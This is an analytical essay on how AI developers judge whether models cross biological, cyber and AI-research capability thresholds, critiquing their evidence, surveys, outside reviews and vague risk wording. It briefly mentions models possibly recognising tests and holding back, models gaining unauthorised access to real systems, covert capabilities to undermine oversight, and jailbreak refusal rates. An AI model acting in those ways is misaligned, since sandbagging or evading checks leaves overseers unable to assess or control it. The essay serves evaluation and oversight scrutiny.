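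Anthropic applied the rule to Claude Opus 4 and released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against misuse and theft that the company had not used before. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 was clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some of the proxy tasks for weapons work, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. The uplift trial, in which Opus 4 came just short of a cut-off, also supported the decision. Anthropic weighed all the results together, focusing on the comparison with the previous model.

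Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, kept the older protections. Anthropic explained in a footnote that Opus 4 had done better on virus acquisition tasks, behaved more worryingly when experts probed it, and used tools more effectively. Sonnet 4's gains over Sonnet 3.7 were "more modest" and did not approach the level of concern.

The footnote lists the kinds of evidence but gives no scores. It mainly establishes that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, but the rule required a judgement of how far Sonnet 4 was below the threshold. Anthropic had judged Sonnet 3.7 to be sufficiently far below the threshold but could not say the same of Opus 4, so the limit of what Anthropic would accept lay somewhere between those two models. Sonnet 4 was also between them, so the comparison with Opus 4 doesn't show which side of the limit Sonnet 4 was on.

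Anthropic described its decision on Opus 4 as a proactive precaution, but its own rule seems to have left it no other way to release the model, because it had not determined that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold. It was still evaluating this and expected that it might remove the protections if the result was reassuring. The uncertainty continued through the release of Claude Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 in February 2026, and in July Anthropic still found it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1.

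### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

OpenAI made a similar decision two months after Anthropic but worded it differently. Its ChatGPT agent could research a question in many steps, operate a web browser and run code. In the summary of the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, dated 17 July 2025, OpenAI said it would "treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry and activate the matching safeguards. It added that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

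The summary cites no test result for the decision, so a reader can't tell from it how OpenAI combined the results. "Definitive" is also an odd standard to mention, because the sentence is true whether the evidence falls just short of it or is almost absent. The summary does make clear that OpenAI was choosing safeguards without claiming to have found that the model could help novices make weapons.

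### From Mythos 5 to Opus 5.5, June to September 2026

Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged all three to be below CB-2. The evidence for the CB-2 judgment differed from model to model.

For Mythos 5, Anthropic called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". One reason for doubt was the exercise in which teams led by generalists beat teams led by specialists. Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That is very close to the kind of help described in the old CB-2 wording, which Anthropic had replaced in May, a few weeks before this card. Under the old wording, the statement about uplift would have been much harder to reconcile with "does not cross", although Mythos 5 might still have stayed below the old threshold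 because that threshold also required a far larger catastrophe.

The determination for Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on expert judgement, because the model had passed cut-offs on the relevant automated tests. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers agreed that the model probably doesn't cross CB-2, but they were less satisfied with the evidence. Most of it came from experts who found the model weak in strategic judgement, original ideas and calibrated technical advice. The reviewers thought there may have been fewer than ten of these experts. Only three assessed the model's help with chemical weapons.

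The reviewers also suspected that Anthropic had given the model too little computing effort on the RNA design task. Human participants had two to three hours, which the reviewers priced at $150 to $250 an hour, while the model had one million tokens, worth about $50. They estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. Mythos 5.1 did better with a larger allowance, but it could also study earlier attempts in that condition, so the extra effort may not explain the whole improvement.

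The reviewers' main objection was that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological evidence, although it had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to examine for other risks. That objection is hard to answer, because when a determination depends on a few people's impressions, about the only check available is a review by a second group with access to their notes.

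Three weeks later, Anthropic again used a comparison to assess Opus 5.5, reporting that the model's chemical and biological results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1. The conclusion about Opus 5.5 therefore depends on the same few experts' opinions of Mythos 5.1.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, November 2026

OpenAI at first could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had Critical cyber capability, but by September it had found that the model met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the change.

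Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the flaws it tests in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in the same JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on the new test than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing much less text, and it found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

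OpenAI still had to make a judgement, because one route to Critical requires working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" and the expert assessments it described covered one browser and one operating system. Both are among the harder targets, so it is reasonable to expect a model that can defeat them to defeat others. This is still an inference, and the published evidence doesn't show how many systems would count as "many".

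In November, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol both met the Critical threshold for cyber and the High threshold for biology and chemistry, according to the card as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI also called them the most capable models it had released for cyber tasks.

Outside results on GPT-6.2 Astra appeared two weeks after the release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which went through a security review and has no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. The model's true success rate on this network is therefore unlikely to be below about 78%, since a model at that rate would succeed 12 times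 in a row only 5% of the time. The institute had switched off the cyber safeguards, so the result supports the determination about capability but doesn't show what an ordinary user could achieve.

The results behind the biology verdict changed much less. According to Mowshowitz, results on the tests for High fell slightly, and those on the tests for Critical rose a little overall. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) likewise found "mixed changes" and no distinct jump. The model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about three points above GPT-6 Astra, and improved modestly on a test about human pathogens. It did worse on molecular biology and on highly specialised knowledge. When SecureBio asked a version without biological safeguards to reproduce published biological AI tools, it scored between 77.9% and 106.6% of the published baselines.

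These results leave little doubt that the model is at least High, because it scored far above the human experts on the question sets and OpenAI was already applying the High safeguards to its predecessors. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 "meets" the threshold, which is firmer than its wording for GPT-5.6, which it was only "treating" as High in biology. Saying that GPT-6.2 meets the threshold is a claim about the model that someone could in principle refute.

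It is harder to tell whether the model is Critical in biology. By placing it at High, OpenAI also implied that it is below Critical, and this is the part of the verdict that affects safeguards. Mowshowitz thinks the models probably aren't Critical, but he isn't confident. He also worries that they may recognise tests and hold back, in which case small changes in their scores would mean very little.

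### When a comparison is good evidence

A comparison with an earlier model shows that a new model is below a threshold only if the earlier model is below it and the new model is no stronger in the ways that matter. If a reader is 80% sure of each condition, the comparison guarantees only 60% confidence that the new model is below the threshold, because the chance that at least one condition is false could be as high as 40%. Any further confidence has to come from tests of the new model.

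The CB-2 determination for Opus 5 depends heavily on the second condition. Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on most of the automated biology tests, so those scores could not show that it was weaker. Anthropic instead cited a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a protein design project. The project's goal was 30 proteins that bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a close relative.

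Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. In one run, an early snapshot of Opus 5 gave up part of the goal and delivered 17 unranked designs. In the other, it delivered none and produced no output for the last eight hours. Anthropic traced the failures to the model's tendency to keep checking its own work.

This comparison provides evidence about long projects that short tests can't, but it sets one run against two and uses an unfinished version of the new model. Opus 5 also did slightly worse than Mythos 5 on nearly every measure of the RNA task when both could study earlier attempts. Together, these results make it plausible that Mythos 5 was the stronger model, though a habit like excessive checking might be easy to fix with better instructions or a little more training.

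Anthropic had also left out expert probing and uplift trials for Opus 5, on the grounds that the model did not push the frontier beyond Mythos 5. Skipping them makes sense when the new model is clearly weaker. It makes less sense when the two models' automated scores are level, because those methods are the most likely to reveal whether the new model is more capable.

Comparing each model only with the previous one can also hide a large total gain. The difference between two scores on the virology test has a margin of error of about seven or eight points, so a developer could truthfully call a six-point gain too small to be meaningful. After four such gains, the newest model would score 24 points above the first, but no single card would have reported a meaningful change. If the first model was 20 points below the level of concern, the newest would be above it.

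A developer can avoid this by comparing each model with a fixed reference, such as the last model that went through a full assessment with people, and by stating how far below the threshold that reference was. Anthropic partly restarted the chain of comparisons with Mythos 5.1, which experts examined directly. But it didn't estimate how far Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2, so when it called Opus 5.5 "only modestly" different, readers couldn't know whether the difference was small enough to keep Opus 5.5 below the threshold.

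Comparing models is much safer when it leads to more caution. Anthropic treated Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities because it was broadly more capable than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which already had the stronger protections. If Anthropic had overestimated Sonnet 4.6, the mistake would inconvenience some users but would not expose anyone to a dangerous model.

### From "lacks the capability" to "has adequate safeguards"

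Once a developer accepts that a model has crossed a capability threshold, or treats it as if it had, the developer has to base its case for release on the safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes capability thresholds as marking abilities that may pose unacceptable risk "absent effective mitigation measures". A model that crosses a threshold can therefore still be acceptable to release if the measures are effective.

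In some ways, outsiders are better placed to check conclusions that rest on safeguards, because testers can attack safeguards but cannot ethically test whether a model enables a biological attack. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and monitoring provide further layers of protection, and OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A reader can ask what was in the 8.5% of requests that GPT-6 Astra did not refuse and how many of them the other layers would stop.

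Safeguards can also change faster than capabilities. With the biological classifiers switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests in a SecureBio test about evading DNA synthesis screening. Earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. Every version with the full production safeguards had also refused every request, so ordinary users would not have had access to this help. But refusals without the classifiers had almost disappeared between one model and the next, and a determination about capability would not have revealed that.

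Safeguards are adequate only against particular attackers, so a precise capability determination still matters for CB-2. Anthropic designed ASL-3 security to stop theft by non-state groups, and its classifiers to make it hard for people with basic technical training to get extended help. CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams with scientific training, who could put more effort into a jailbreak. If Opus 5 or Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2, safeguards built for CB-1 might not be enough.

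A developer also needs safeguards against the model itself, because refusing harmful requests from the public doesn't stop the model from taking unauthorised actions. For Critical cyber capability, OpenAI considers both misuse by attackers and unauthorised actions by the model, including during development.

### Do thresholds at the dangerous end favour "not crossed"?

gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels*, an article labelled as AI-generated, presents the verdict on Mythos 5 as proof of a structural flaw. Its stated source is a single post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, and much of its wording is the same. The two pages therefore count as one argument, even though gentic.news marks its article "corroborated".

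The original includes several qualifications that the gentic.news version leaves out. The author offers a personal proposal, says they lack the expertise to define the new levels, and stresses that the bias can arise without bad faith. The author also thinks developers are right to be careful about declaring a crossing on weak evidence.

The argument is sound within limits. CB-2 describes a complete process, from designing a weapon to using it. A developer would need evidence about the whole process to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, and it can't ethically test the whole process. But it can conclude that the model hasn't crossed if just one part is missing or doubtful. Suppose a threshold requires five separate abilities, and testers have an independent 90% chance of recognising each one when it is present. They would recognise all five in only 59% of the models that have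 them (0.9⁵), and the other 41% would appear to lack at least one.

Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help with the key stages of weapons work. A model could be useful at most stages and still fit that description.

But the position of the threshold is only one cause of the bias. The Critical threshold for cyber also describes a complete process, and OpenAI still found that Astra had crossed it, because testers can safely run a whole attack on a computer in a laboratory. This finding is good evidence that the bias is worst where nobody can test the full process.

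The burden of proof also affects the determination. Under Anthropic's 2025 rule, a missing piece of evidence led to stronger protections for Opus 4. If Anthropic had required itself to show that Mythos 5 was sufficiently far below CB-2, "a much less clear judgment" would hardly have been enough.

The LessWrong author proposes keeping the existing thresholds and adding warning levels before them. Each level would depend on something a developer can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task in an uplift trial or how much human correction the model needs. The developer would decide beforehand which result calls for more protection. Anthropic already collects such data, including graders' estimates of how long people would need to reproduce a piece of work without the model. If Anthropic had set a warning level at ten working days, for example, the rise from 8.4 for Opus 5.5 to 15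 for Claude Mythos 5.2 would have called for more protection.

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds already work somewhat like this, as did the safety margin in Anthropic's first policy. New warning levels would face the same difficulty as that margin because tests keep changing, and a developer could revise the levels when a model came close to them. But a warning level is easier to honour than a threshold that may delay a release, so a developer would have less reason to explain a result away.

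## Judging AI research automation after the tests saturate

Strong models now pass most of the tests that developers once used to show that AI couldn't do AI research. Anthropic has turned instead to its staff's opinions and trends across its models. This evidence supports the claim that its models can't yet replace its researchers, but it gives much weaker support for the claim that AI hasn't doubled the pace of progress.

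Outside evaluators have the same difficulty. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update on public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### Replacing researchers and doubling the pace

Anthropic reaches its AI research threshold if it has a model that could replace its researchers or if it doubles the pace of AI progress. These two conditions require different evidence.

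Task scores help in judging whether a model can replace researchers, because a model that fails at ordinary research tasks can't do their job. They are much less useful for judging how much a model speeds up research. A model that fails half its tasks could still double the pace if the tasks it passes were the ones holding researchers up, and one that passes every task might change little if researchers spend most of their time waiting for computing power.

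### From sixteen answers to "very low"

For the Claude Opus 4.5 card in November 2025, Anthropic surveyed 18 employees, most of them heavy users of its coding tool. None thought the model could fully take over an entry-level research job, although they reported being twice as productive with it at the median and more than three times as productive on average.

For Claude Opus 4.6, three months later, Anthropic surveyed 16 technical staff and deliberately included people from outside the group of heaviest users. It asked whether the model was more than 50% likely to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding. No one answered yes. Respondents thought the model couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They estimated that it raised their productivity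 by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

In its *Risk Report* of February 2026, Anthropic listed the survey with its other evidence on Opus 4.6.

| Evidence | Result | What it could still show |
|---|---|---|
| Hard subset of SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software problems | 21.24 of 45 solved on average | The model fails at many problems that engineers can solve |
| First internal set of AI research tasks | At or near saturation on most tasks | Very little about the model's limits |
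| Second internal set of AI research tasks | 0.613, against a rule-out cut-off of 0.6 | No longer a rule-out for entry-level ability |
| Staff survey | No yes among 16 people | What a small group of users believed |
| Progress across successive models | "Relatively steady", with low confidence | Weak evidence against a large acceleration |

The designer of the second set of tasks had set 0.6 as the score equivalent to an entry-level researcher, based on judgement. Once Opus 4.6 passed that score, the survey became the most direct evidence that the model was below that level. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was neither at nor very close to the point of fully automating research. Because of these limits, it rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low".

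That reasoning holds for full replacement, because a model that can't do the most junior job can't do everyone's, but it doesn't cover a large acceleration in which people keep their jobs. If anything, the survey was evidence of such an acceleration, since half the respondents thought the model had at least doubled their output.

A survey of 16 people could also miss a sizeable minority with a different view. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random, getting no yes answers would be compatible with up to about 17% of all its technical staff answering yes (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05). If that minority included the people who had worked hardest to automate their own jobs, their opinions would deserve more weight than average.

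### METR's review of the February report

METR published its review of this part of the report in May 2026. The reviewers drew on additional non-public material from Anthropic and on what they had learned in an earlier review. They agreed that the risk was very low but found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. If they had seen only Anthropic's evidence, they would probably have disagreed with it.

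METR objected mainly that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small, the response options were too coarse, and the framing was poor. METR also had reason to distrust people's estimates of their own productivity. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had actually taken 19% longer. The trial shows that users can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them, though Anthropic's staff may not have overestimated by as much, since the tools in the trial were much weaker than Opus 4.6.

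The reviewers also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. And they found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted one missing response as a no. With the correct count of 15 answers, the share of staff who might have said yes rises only from about 17% to 18%, but readers of the public report had no way of finding the mistake.

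Evidence that appeared after Anthropic released Opus 4.6 persuaded METR to accept the rating. METR's own evaluations indicated that the model couldn't do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them. The lack of reports is moderately good evidence when anyone can use the model, but it would be much weaker evidence if only the developer could, because the developer could keep such a success secret.

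METR recommended larger surveys with different framing and finer response options, and more evidence that would give early warning of an acceleration. METR also wrote an updated review in anticipation of changes Anthropic had prepared to the public report. In the updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It advised readers to start with the original review, which assessed the report as METR had first received it.

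### The August 2026 figures

By its August risk report, Anthropic had a new test, CoBench, of whether a model could substitute for researchers. According to Mowshowitz, CoBench gives a model problems that Anthropic's staff encountered and eventually solved, and measures how often the model finds the root cause. Anthropic removed the problems that Claude Mythos Preview could already diagnose reliably. On the rest, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an internal model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully substitute for its research staff would score about 85%. Axios reported that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

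Removing the easier problems keeps the test from saturating, but it also makes the scores lower than the models' success rate on the original problems. For example, if Anthropic had removed a third of the original problems and Model 2 could solve all the removed ones, its success rate on the full set would be about 75% (1/3 + 2/3 × 62.8%). The test also leaves out deciding which problems are worth solving, and it contains no problems that the staff tried and failed to solve.

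Mythos 5 scored below Mythos Preview on CoBench, but when METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026, the model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview. This may be because the two tests measure different skills.

Model 2 showed a more modest gain on Anthropic's capability index (AECI), the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates with about a month of progress. He guesses that the index understates Model 2's abilities because Anthropic built the model for internal work and didn't give it a full set of general skills. If so, the CoBench result is more relevant here, since the threshold concerns Anthropic's own research. Two more gains as large as Model 2's over Mythos 5 would take the CoBench score past 85%.

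Anthropic relied partly on interviews to assess AI's effect on other fields. Its estimate that AI had sped up robotics research by 10% came from one person.

Anthropic rated the risk "low" because its models couldn't replace its research staff and because its leading indicators, which are meant to detect a change in pace early, showed an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. It was also fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, though it believed AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend.

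The company had less confidence in this rating than before because its best task-based tests had saturated. The rating had risen one level since the February report, from "very low" to "low", although *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary by a security blogger, describes it as staying at "low".

Anthropic also regards a doubled pace as an early warning, well short of the danger it fears most. In that scenario, AI research compounds until a single year brings gains equivalent to 1,000 to 10 billion times as much computing power. Reaching the lower figure would take just over three times the normal pace, not far above the doubling that serves as the warning, if a normal year brings a 9-fold gain, as in Anthropic's example. Tripling that pace would bring a 729-fold gain (9 × 9 × 9).

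In the September card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic kept the rating at "low", partly because the model's ability to speed up research was "in line with current trends". Matching the trend is reassuring only if the trend isn't accelerating, which was the question at issue.

Anthropic added that METR's external testing was consistent with its own assessment. But METR's September 2026 assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers and an interview with an employee. METR also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. Reviewing the same evidence can catch bad reasoning, but METR's agreement adds little if the underlying numbers are wrong.

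In its summaries for individual models, METR is also firmer about whether AI can replace researchers than about the pace of research. It thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, although METR's tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on the model's ability. In observations from September 2026, METR also thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, though it found the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

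### METR's November reviews

METR examined the question of pace much more directly in a longer investigation. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data, and time with researchers who could explain them. METR also read a private version of the August risk report. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

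In its review of 5 November, METR concluded that the risk was low and that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold. These conclusions are compatible if a doubled pace is only a warning.

METR thought a crossing was plausible mainly because the public and private versions of the report differed. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

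METR is right about the wording. "Less than 2" is accurate for an estimate of 1.97, but it would be equally accurate for 1.2, and a reader would reasonably assume that Anthropic had some margin. But "plausible" doesn't mean "probable", and Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which came out the same day, covers a later period and draws on more evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its central finding as capabilities advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and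 it saw no bottleneck that would prevent progress from speeding up further.

This finding depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could suggest one jump, at Mythos Preview, and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The internal models don't fit that reading, and adding the most recent of them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from her colleagues' report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her judgement rests on evidence up to October, so it doesn't contradict her colleagues' view of July.

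Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic allowed METR to share its highest-level conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, because publishing methods that speed up AI research could increase the risk being assessed. METR did get the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also explained that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which left researchers at both organisations very uncertain.

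Zinner uses Anthropic's stock-market filings to trace how the company's own account changed during the same weeks. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred. On 9 November, it said its assessment that the threshold had not been met with Mythos 5.2 was "uncertain". The next day, relying largely on forecasts, it declared that it had met the threshold.

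Using forecasts makes sense because benchmark trends lag behind the research that produces them. If Anthropic waited until it could prove a doubling from the scores, its safeguards could come a model generation too late. But METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't publish, so the determination rests on evidence that readers can't examine. Anthropic also doesn't specify in the filing which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. The hidden evidence led to the more cautious conclusion, so the secrecy is easier to accept than if Anthropic had used such evidence to claim that the threshold was still far away.

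### OpenAI's split verdict

In November 2026, OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Astra reaches the High level for AI self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol doesn't, although it had given the two models the same levels for cyber and biology.

A model meets the High threshold if its contribution is equivalent to that of a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. The threshold applies to each model separately, so two models released together can fall on different sides of it. OpenAI can compare each model's work with that of engineers, and doesn't have to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI. A test like CoBench would be useful for this comparison. To separate Astra from Sol, OpenAI needs a measure on which the two models still differ, and a saturated test can't provide one.

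The verdict on Astra therefore can't be compared directly with Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5.2. A model could help every researcher as much as a good engineer would without doubling the pace of progress, for instance if computing power were the main constraint. OpenAI would have to measure the pace of progress to apply the fivefold speed-up criterion in its Critical level.

### Two ways to count a doubling

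Measuring whether research is "twice as fast" requires choosing what to count. Code is easy to count, but the amount of code can grow much faster than research progress. In a discussion of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, one reader considers a case where programming takes half of a researcher's time and the other half is a strict bottleneck. Useful output then can't more than double, however fast the programming becomes. If AI made programming eight times faster, a 100-hour project would take 50 + 50/8, or about 56 hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

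A capability index is closer to what Anthropic's threshold describes, but it needs a scale on which equal steps represent equal progress. Index points are a convention, so a 10-point gain may be harder to achieve, or matter more, at one level than at another. METR's finding also concerns well-specified tasks, as Brinsa notes, and progress on vaguer work, such as choosing a research direction, could be slower. AP (2026) simplified the result, reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

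Even with an agreed scale, the conclusion can depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose a company's models gained 10 index points a year before AI contributed much to research, and now gain 20. Suppose also that the company has bought more computing power, which alone would have raised the pace to 14 points a year.

| Baseline | Calculation | Speed-up | Has the pace doubled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's earlier pace | 20 ÷ 10 | 2.0 | Yes |
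| The pace it would have today without AI | 20 ÷ 14 | 1.4 | No |

Both definitions are reasonable. A government concerned with how quickly the world must adapt would care about the actual change in pace. Someone studying whether AI progress speeds up further AI progress would want to isolate AI's contribution, which is 6 of the 10 extra points in this example. The example fits METR's judgement that AI probably explains most of Anthropic's acceleration, and it shows that a company could meet METR's description without AI alone having doubled the pace.

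Anthropic's policy defines the baseline partly as the pace it would expect "without significant AI contributions", which could fit either row. The policy also requires automation to account for "a substantial part" of the doubling, which suggests that the baseline is the earlier pace. If it were today's pace without AI, AI would account for the whole doubling by definition, and the requirement would be redundant. If the baseline is the earlier pace, METR's central estimate puts Anthropic roughly at the threshold. However, the policy also requires the pace to be double the fastest that the company sustained without AI's help, and the trend to seem likely to accelerate further.

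The interval of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to show whether Anthropic is above or below 2. Anthropic could make its next determination much easier to check if, before the data come in, it published which index it will use, which period sets the baseline, whether unreleased models count, and how it will reach a conclusion if the range includes 2.

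## What "very low", "low" and "unlikely" mean in a risk rating

When Anthropic rates a risk "very low" or "low", readers learn roughly how the risk compares with others the company has rated, but not how likely the company thinks a catastrophe is. Anthropic publishes its arguments and has raised a rating when its confidence fell, so the ratings depend on evidence. But the words are vague, so two people can agree on a rating while having very different probabilities in mind.

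### What each hedge limits

Hedges in risk conclusions qualify how likely something is, how large it is, which cases count, what evidence the developer has, or what the developer is comparing. The evidence needed to refute a conclusion depends on which kind of hedge it uses.

"Unlikely" sets an upper limit on a probability. Anthropic claims in its August 2026 risk report that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning abilities to deliberately undermine the oversight that the company relies on. Finding one model with such abilities would be strong evidence against the claim but wouldn't refute it, because unlikely things sometimes turn out to be true. The claim is false only if the evidence justified a higher probability than "unlikely" allows, and nobody can check that without knowing what range the word covers.

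METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 "do not pose a significant risk" of certain actions. "Significant" refers to the size of the risk, so to show that the conclusion is false, a critic would need to know how large a risk must be to count as significant. Anthropic came closest to giving a figure in a footnote to its February 2026 risk report, which explained that a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe could mean a proportional rise of 50% or more, for example from 2% to 3%. The footnote shows roughly what harm Anthropic has in mind, but not how likely a model must be to cause it before the risk stops being "very low".

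The conclusion about Opus 4 and 4.1 is also limited to "autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". In the pilot report, Anthropic (2025) excluded harm that stems mainly from what a human intends. The conclusion could therefore still be true if a criminal used Opus 4 in an attack, or if the model wiped a customer's data by mistake.

The phrase "no indication", which Anthropic used about the cyber abilities of Claude Opus 5.5, limits a claim to the evidence the developer has seen. The claim would be false if Anthropic had left out an indication it had seen, but it would still be true if the model had the ability and nobody had noticed.

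The reliability of a rating like "very low" depends on the search behind it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates this. In July, the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents of unauthorised access to real systems. In August, it discovered that its search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

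The larger scan also found the four known incidents. This is mildly reassuring, since a scan that caught only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). But Anthropic already knew what the four looked like when it designed the scan, which makes the result less reassuring.

Comparisons are easy to misread because they don't give the absolute level of risk. In April 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "higher than for previous models". That would be false if an earlier model had posed as much risk, but it could be true whether the new risk was one in a million or one in ten. A "low" rating can also be an implicit comparison. In February of that year, Anthropic committed to assessing both the risk its models add to the risk from other developers and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The added risk can be low because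 competitors' models are just as dangerous.

### What people understand by "unlikely"

Sherman Kent, an analyst at the CIA, described the trouble with such words in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951, his office had written that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what odds that meant, Kent answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him, and their answers ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance.

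Kent wanted analysts to tie each phrase to a range of probabilities. US intelligence agencies now do this under *Intelligence Community Directive 203*, their 2015 standard for analytic writing. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has its own scale.

| Term | Directive 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
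| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Lowest term on the scale | "Almost no chance": 1–5% | "Exceptionally unlikely": 0–1% |

The same word can therefore mean different things at two careful institutions. A US intelligence analyst would call an event with a 40% chance "unlikely", but the IPCC would call it "about as likely as not". An event with a 2% chance is "unlikely" on the IPCC scale, where the ranges overlap, but Directive 203 places it two levels below "unlikely".

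Readers can misinterpret probability terms even when a report publishes a scale defining them. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the words conveyed. The volunteers' answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They interpreted "very likely" as less than the official minimum of 90%, and "very unlikely" as more than the official maximum of 10%. Many did so even with the IPCC's definitions available to them.

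Budescu and colleagues repeated the work in 24 countries in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014) and found much the same pattern. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the numerical range next to the probability word.

If people read AI risk reports in the same way, many will take "very unlikely" to mean a higher chance than the developer intended. In a safety document, overestimating the risk is less harmful than underestimating it. But readers also differed widely in their interpretations, so a developer can't correct for the error by choosing a stronger word.

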